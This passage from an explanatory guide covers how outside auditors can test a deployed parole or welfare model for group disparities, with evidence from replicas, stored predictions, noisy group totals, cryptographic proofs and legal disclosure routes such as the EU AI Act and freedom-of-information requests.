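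Real evidence from users may not match the organisation's records exactly. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor can still use it by estimating how many mismatches to expect from an honest organisation. In their simulation, the auditor inferred people's gender from their first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. With 127 checks out of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70 percent chance of detecting an organisation that had changed about a third of women's unfavourable decisions. The expected mismatch rate must come from an independent source, because the organisation could overstate it to pass off its own alterations as ordinary mismatches.

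### Version records and cryptographic proof

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. A letter may describe a decision by an earlier version of the model, or the organisation may have used a different setup for the audit. In *Same Model, Different People*, the 8-bit format changed 1.8 percent of the smaller language model's decisions. At that rate, an auditor with 50 letters would find at least one mismatch about 60 percent of the time even if nobody had altered anything. For a language model, the auditor should therefore count the mismatches and check whether they mostly favour one group.

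To rule out innocent causes, the auditor needs to know which version made each decision. With every decision, the organisation can record the date, version number, technical setup and a hash of the model file, which is a short code that, for practical purposes, changes whenever any part of the file changes. If the auditor receives the hash before the audit, they can later check whether a file matches the original. But a matching hash doesn't show that the file produced a particular answer.

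A zero-knowledge proof can show that the predictions come from the model in use, without revealing that model. The organisation commits to a model, then supplies each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the stated input. Godinot and colleagues describe several systems that use such proofs for fairness audits, including one from 2025 that covers data a model receives during deployment. The organisation has to cooperate, and the proofs can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

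Some verification methods for large models accept any output within a small tolerance, because different computers round differently. This leaves decisions close to the threshold in doubt.

Even an exact proof covers only the calculation. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that such proofs don't show that the data an auditor enters are the model's real answers. The parole board could prove that a committed model produced every answer in the audit while using another model for its actual decisions. To detect this, the auditor would still need the letters from former prisoners, or a proof sent to each prisoner with the decision.

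## Deciding which access is adequate

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. The table covers six questions about the parole model. It assumes that the data cover the people the board uses the model on and that any predictions came from that model. "Conditional" means the access is adequate only under the stated condition.

| Question | Group totals | Stored predictions | Query access | Replica |
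|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap in decisions? | Adequate: the metric needs only counts | Adequate: the auditor can count the rows | Conditional: needs complete records for a representative set of people | Conditional: must meet the requirements below |
| Is there a gap in error rates? | Conditional: needs totals split by outcome | Conditional: needs outcomes for the same people | Conditional: needs complete records and outcomes | Conditional: as above, with outcomes the model has not influenced |
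| What drives the gap? | Inadequate: no features | Conditional: a mimic can suggest causes if the file has the main features | Conditional: the auditor must be able to vary every feature | Inadequate: shows what drives the replica |
| Would changing one input change the decision? | Inadequate: no individual records | Inadequate: no new inputs | Adequate: the auditor can resubmit the altered record | Inadequate: shows only how the replica would respond |
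| Did the model treat this person correctly? | Inadequate: no individual records | Conditional: needs the person's record and a standard of correctness | Conditional: needs the record as it stood at the time | Inadequate: may decide differently about the same person |
| Would the training recipe tend to produce a gap? | Inadequate: covers one model | Inadequate: covers one model | Inadequate: covers one model | Conditional: needs the recipe, similar data and many replicas |

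A replica is the best choice only for the last question. For the first two, it is a substitute for predictions the auditor couldn't get. An auditor should never use a replica to judge an individual case, because two equally accurate models can give different predictions for many people. A prisoner who wants to challenge a flag needs the actual prediction and the record it was based on. Even then, "correctly" could mean that the record was accurate or that the board followed its own rules, so the term needs a definition.

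The table omits access to the model's internal workings because it adds little to the first two answers. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, giving the auditor more queries generally reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who is refused internal access could therefore ask for more predictions.

More queries don't make up for limited access when an auditor suspects that the answers are false. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered some queries with the model's response to a different, similar input. A detector given only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it had. It did better when given the model's scores, and better still when given some of the internal layers.

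### Conditions for relying on a replica

A replica's result is evidence about the deployed model only if the auditor can show the following:

1. The organisation trained the model on data. Some public-sector tools are rules that officials wrote by hand, so there is no training to repeat.
2. The auditor's outcome is the one the model was trained to predict.
3. The auditor knows the features, the model class, the main settings, and either the threshold or the share of people flagged.
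4. The training rows come from a similar population and period, and the deployed model has not influenced which outcomes they contain.
5. The replica matches what is known about the deployed model, such as its accuracy.
6. Many replicas give similar results, including under different guesses about anything the organisation has not disclosed.

The first condition rules out more systems than an auditor might expect. About 10 percent of the tools on the UK government's public register are rule-based classification systems, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). A replica of such a tool would learn what predicts the outcome instead of the rules officials wrote. It could also miss the most likely fault. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that hand-coded systems have typically failed because someone coded a rule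 incorrectly or the software distorted the policy.

An auditor who has a system's rules does not need a replica. The Dutch student finance agency used a simple set of rules from 2012 to 2023 to help it check student grants. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the agency gave outside auditors data and documentation, and how their audits showed that the system was discriminatory.

The second condition can fail even when an organisation has publicly described its model's purpose. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports on an audit of a Latin American country's system for identifying children at risk. The system was meant to help prevent violations of children's rights, but its model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The auditors tested five possible outcomes and found that this one had been chosen because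 the model could predict it best. An outsider who relied on the stated purpose and trained a replica on recorded abuse would have built a model that predicted a different outcome from the deployed one.

The same audit shows why matching a published accuracy figure is weak evidence that a replica behaves like the deployed model. The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but many different models could reach that figure because the event occurred for only about 3 in every 1,000 children and most of the others were easy to rank as low risk.

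If the auditor can meet only some of the conditions, the report should claim less. For the parole model, the wording might be:

| What the auditor has established | Wording the report can use |
|---|---|
| All six conditions | "Models built by the board's method flag Black prisoners more often than White prisoners, by 5 to 21 percentage points. The board's own model probably does too, unless it is unusual for its method." |
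| Some settings are guesses, but every plausible guess gives a gap | "Every plausible reconstruction of the model flags Black prisoners more often. The board has not disclosed the settings needed to estimate the size of the gap." |
| The gap appears under some guesses only | "The available information does not show whether the model flags Black prisoners more often. The answer depends on the depth of its decision trees, which the board has not disclosed." |
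| The outcome or population is wrong | No statement about the board's model |

None of these shows that the board's model has a gap of a particular size. Zaccour and colleagues are similarly cautious about replicas, which they consider reliable under the favourable conditions of their simulations but "highly likely to produce misleading results" under worse ones. The warning about worse conditions is a sensible judgement rather than a measured result, because the simulations did not test most of those conditions.

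### A case with 5,000 rows

Suppose the parole auditor has 5,000 rows, 57.5 percent for Black prisoners and 42.5 percent for White prisoners, as in the Georgia data. The model flags about 70 percent of people, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 0.05. With the deployed model's predictions, the margin of error is about ±0.026. Using a replica with a 70/30 split leaves only 1,500 rows for measurement, which widens the margin to about ±0.047 before any replication error is included.

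Both audits have margins below 0.05, but that does not guarantee that either will detect a gap of 0.05. The auditor detects a gap only if the interval excludes zero, and sampling error will often push the estimate below the true value. If the true gap is 0.05 and the margin is 0.047, an estimate only 0.003 too low will be inconclusive.

| Source of decisions | Measurement rows | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 |
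|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 5,000 | ±0.026 | 97% |
| Replica, 50/50 split | 2,500 | ±0.036 | 77% |
| Replica, 70/30 split | 1,500 | ±0.047 | 55% |

The auditor would need about 2,700 measurement rows for an 80 percent chance. That requires about 2,700 rows in total with predictions, or about 9,000 with a replica and a 70/30 split. Cross-fitting would let the auditor measure on all 5,000 rows and recover most of the lost precision.

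These figures leave out replication error. If that error varied between audits with a standard deviation of 0.006, about the most that the low-disparity parole simulations suggest, the 70/30 margin would grow only from ±0.047 to ±0.048. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would be ±0.061, which is larger than the gap the auditor is looking for. An auditor who still used ±0.047 would then report a gap in about 13 percent of audits of models that had none, instead of the intended 5 percent.

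A few real decisions would help. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 people, chosen at random, show the auditor letters stating whether the board's model flagged them. On their own, the letters give a margin of about ±0.091. The auditor can do better by combining them with cross-fitted replicas:

1. Compute the statistical parity difference (SPD) from the replicas' decisions about all 5,000 people.
2. For each of the 400 people with letters, subtract the replica's decision from the real one, counting a clearance as 1 and a flag as 0.
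3. Average these differences within each group, then subtract the White average from the Black average.
4. Add the result to the replicas' SPD.

This corrects the replication error instead of assuming that it is small. If the replicas disagree with the deployed model on 10 percent of people in each group, the margin is about ±0.068. That is still too wide to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably, but narrow enough to detect the gap of 0.17 in the earlier example. The method depends on the 400 people being a random sample, and former prisoners who volunteer their letters may not be one.

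### Group totals as the fallback

An organisation that won't release individual rows may still release totals, which are often a better fallback than a replica because they describe the deployed model. The margin formula uses only counts, so totals for the 5,000 people would give the same ±0.026 as the rows.

According to Zaccour and colleagues, the confusion matrices in the Dutch childcare-benefits case let the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compare the algorithm's past decisions across gender groups. The institute could not investigate which features produced a disparity, but it didn't need to, because indirect discrimination concerns a rule's effect on a group. Under EU equality law, once someone establishes facts that suggest such discrimination, the other side must justify the rule or show that there was no discrimination.

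The auditor should ask for totals split by group, decision and outcome, along with the period they cover, the threshold, and the number of people left out. It also helps to choose which groups to compare in advance, because an auditor can't work out what happened to foreign women from one table by sex and another by nationality.

Totals can reveal something about individuals, especially in small groups, so an organisation may want to add noise to them. The method Zaccour and colleagues tested typically changes each count by about 1.4/ε people, or about 3 people when ε is 0.5 and 28 when ε is 0.05.

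The table shows the overlap shares for the high-disparity cases. The last column gives the share that the overlap formula predicts from sampling error alone.

| Data | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 66,525 rows | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| New York, 5,000 rows | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| New York, 1,000 rows | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
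| Parole, 7,750 rows | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Parole, 5,000 rows | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Parole, 1,000 rows | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The low-disparity results are less useful, because the paper gives identical figures for 5,000 and 1,000 rows, probably by mistake.

With ε at 1, the overlap shares are about as high as without noise, so any low shares are due to sample size. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that totals for more than 5,000 people can be reliable even with ε at 0.05, while totals for 1,000 people require an ε of about 0.5. But with 5,000 rows and ε at 0.05, only 10 percent of the New York estimates and 45 percent of the parole estimates fell inside the baseline interval.

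A calculation for the 5,000-row case shows what this means in practice, assuming independent noise in each of the eight counts:

| People covered | No noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±0.026 | ±0.026 | ±0.043 |
| 1,000 | ±0.057 | ±0.060 | ±0.18 |

With 5,000 people and strong noise, the auditor could easily detect a gap of 0.17 but would often miss one of 0.05. With 1,000 people, strong noise would make the audit almost useless. An ε of 0.5 reduces the audit's precision very little in either case, so the auditor should ask for an ε of 0.5 or higher. The organisation has to disclose ε and the approximate size of each group, because otherwise the auditor can't calculate the margin.

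As an intermediate option, the auditor can send an analysis to the organisation, which runs it on the real rows and returns noisy totals. Zaccour and colleagues cite a study in which Chen and colleagues evaluated recommendation systems this way. The auditor can ask follow-up questions without seeing anyone's record, although each answer weakens the privacy protection. In their summary for general readers, Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish totals as a minimum and also give auditors secure access to rows.

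### What auditors can lawfully obtain

As of December 2026, an outside auditor in most countries has no general right to a deployed model's predictions. Regulators have the strongest powers. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, remotely where appropriate. They can demand source code if documents and tests are not enough. Article 21 also requires providers to give authorities the automatic logs under the providers' control, which could contain stored predictions. High-risk systems include many that assess eligibility for public benefits or the risk of reoffending.

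These powers will matter more once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a provider may not have created the logs and documents that a regulator would request. A journalist or academic can complain to the regulator but can't use its powers. Data protection authorities may already have the legal power to audit algorithms, but Zaccour and colleagues note that these authorities may lack the resources and usually choose other kinds of investigation.

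The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a direct right of access, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not parole boards or welfare agencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the Act also requires these platforms to undergo regular independent audits, and that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has audit powers under the Online Safety Act.

Access under the Digital Services Act has been incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used test accounts to collect more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around two elections. They then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Up to about half of the content and up to about 83 percent of the accompanying data were missing. One tool allowed only about 1,000 requests per week. For a single Instagram post, the user's browser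 received 236 data fields, while Meta's research API supplied 100.

Some posts that seemed to be missing from Meta's tool may have been failed matches, because the tool gives posts different identifiers from the ones users receive. Both platforms have also changed what they provide since Bekavac and Mayer collected their data in 2024 and 2025. But the European Commission fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers sufficient access, and preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the same obligations. An auditor who gets data this way should check who and what is missing before computing a parity metric.

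For public bodies, freedom-of-information law is often the most practical route, as it was for ProPublica. Currie and Spring (2025) studied requests about automated systems at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which uses machine learning to look for fraud and error in benefit claims. The requests produced 44 internal documents. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, people who accepted the department's initial refusals did not see the same information as those who complained to the Information Commissioner's Office. An auditor should therefore expect to appeal. A request for group totals may succeed where one for individual rows would fail on privacy grounds.

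Individuals in the EU can use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation to request the data an organisation holds about them, which generally include any score. If enough people share the replies with an auditor, the auditor has a set of real predictions. This takes a lot of work, and the participants may be unrepresentative, but the organisation doesn't choose them.

Courts can force disclosure when an organisation won't cooperate, as they did for Koulish and Evans, but litigation is slow and usually needs a claimant affected by the system. UK public authorities facing judicial review have a "duty of candour" to disclose relevant information to the court. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the UK government has used and proposes making algorithm audits part of this duty. A court would then have evidence about the system and the data behind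 it, without relying on what the authority chose to explain.

An auditor who gets access by agreement should settle the right to publish before starting. The auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model had broad access to data because the system's international funder had asked for the audit. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.
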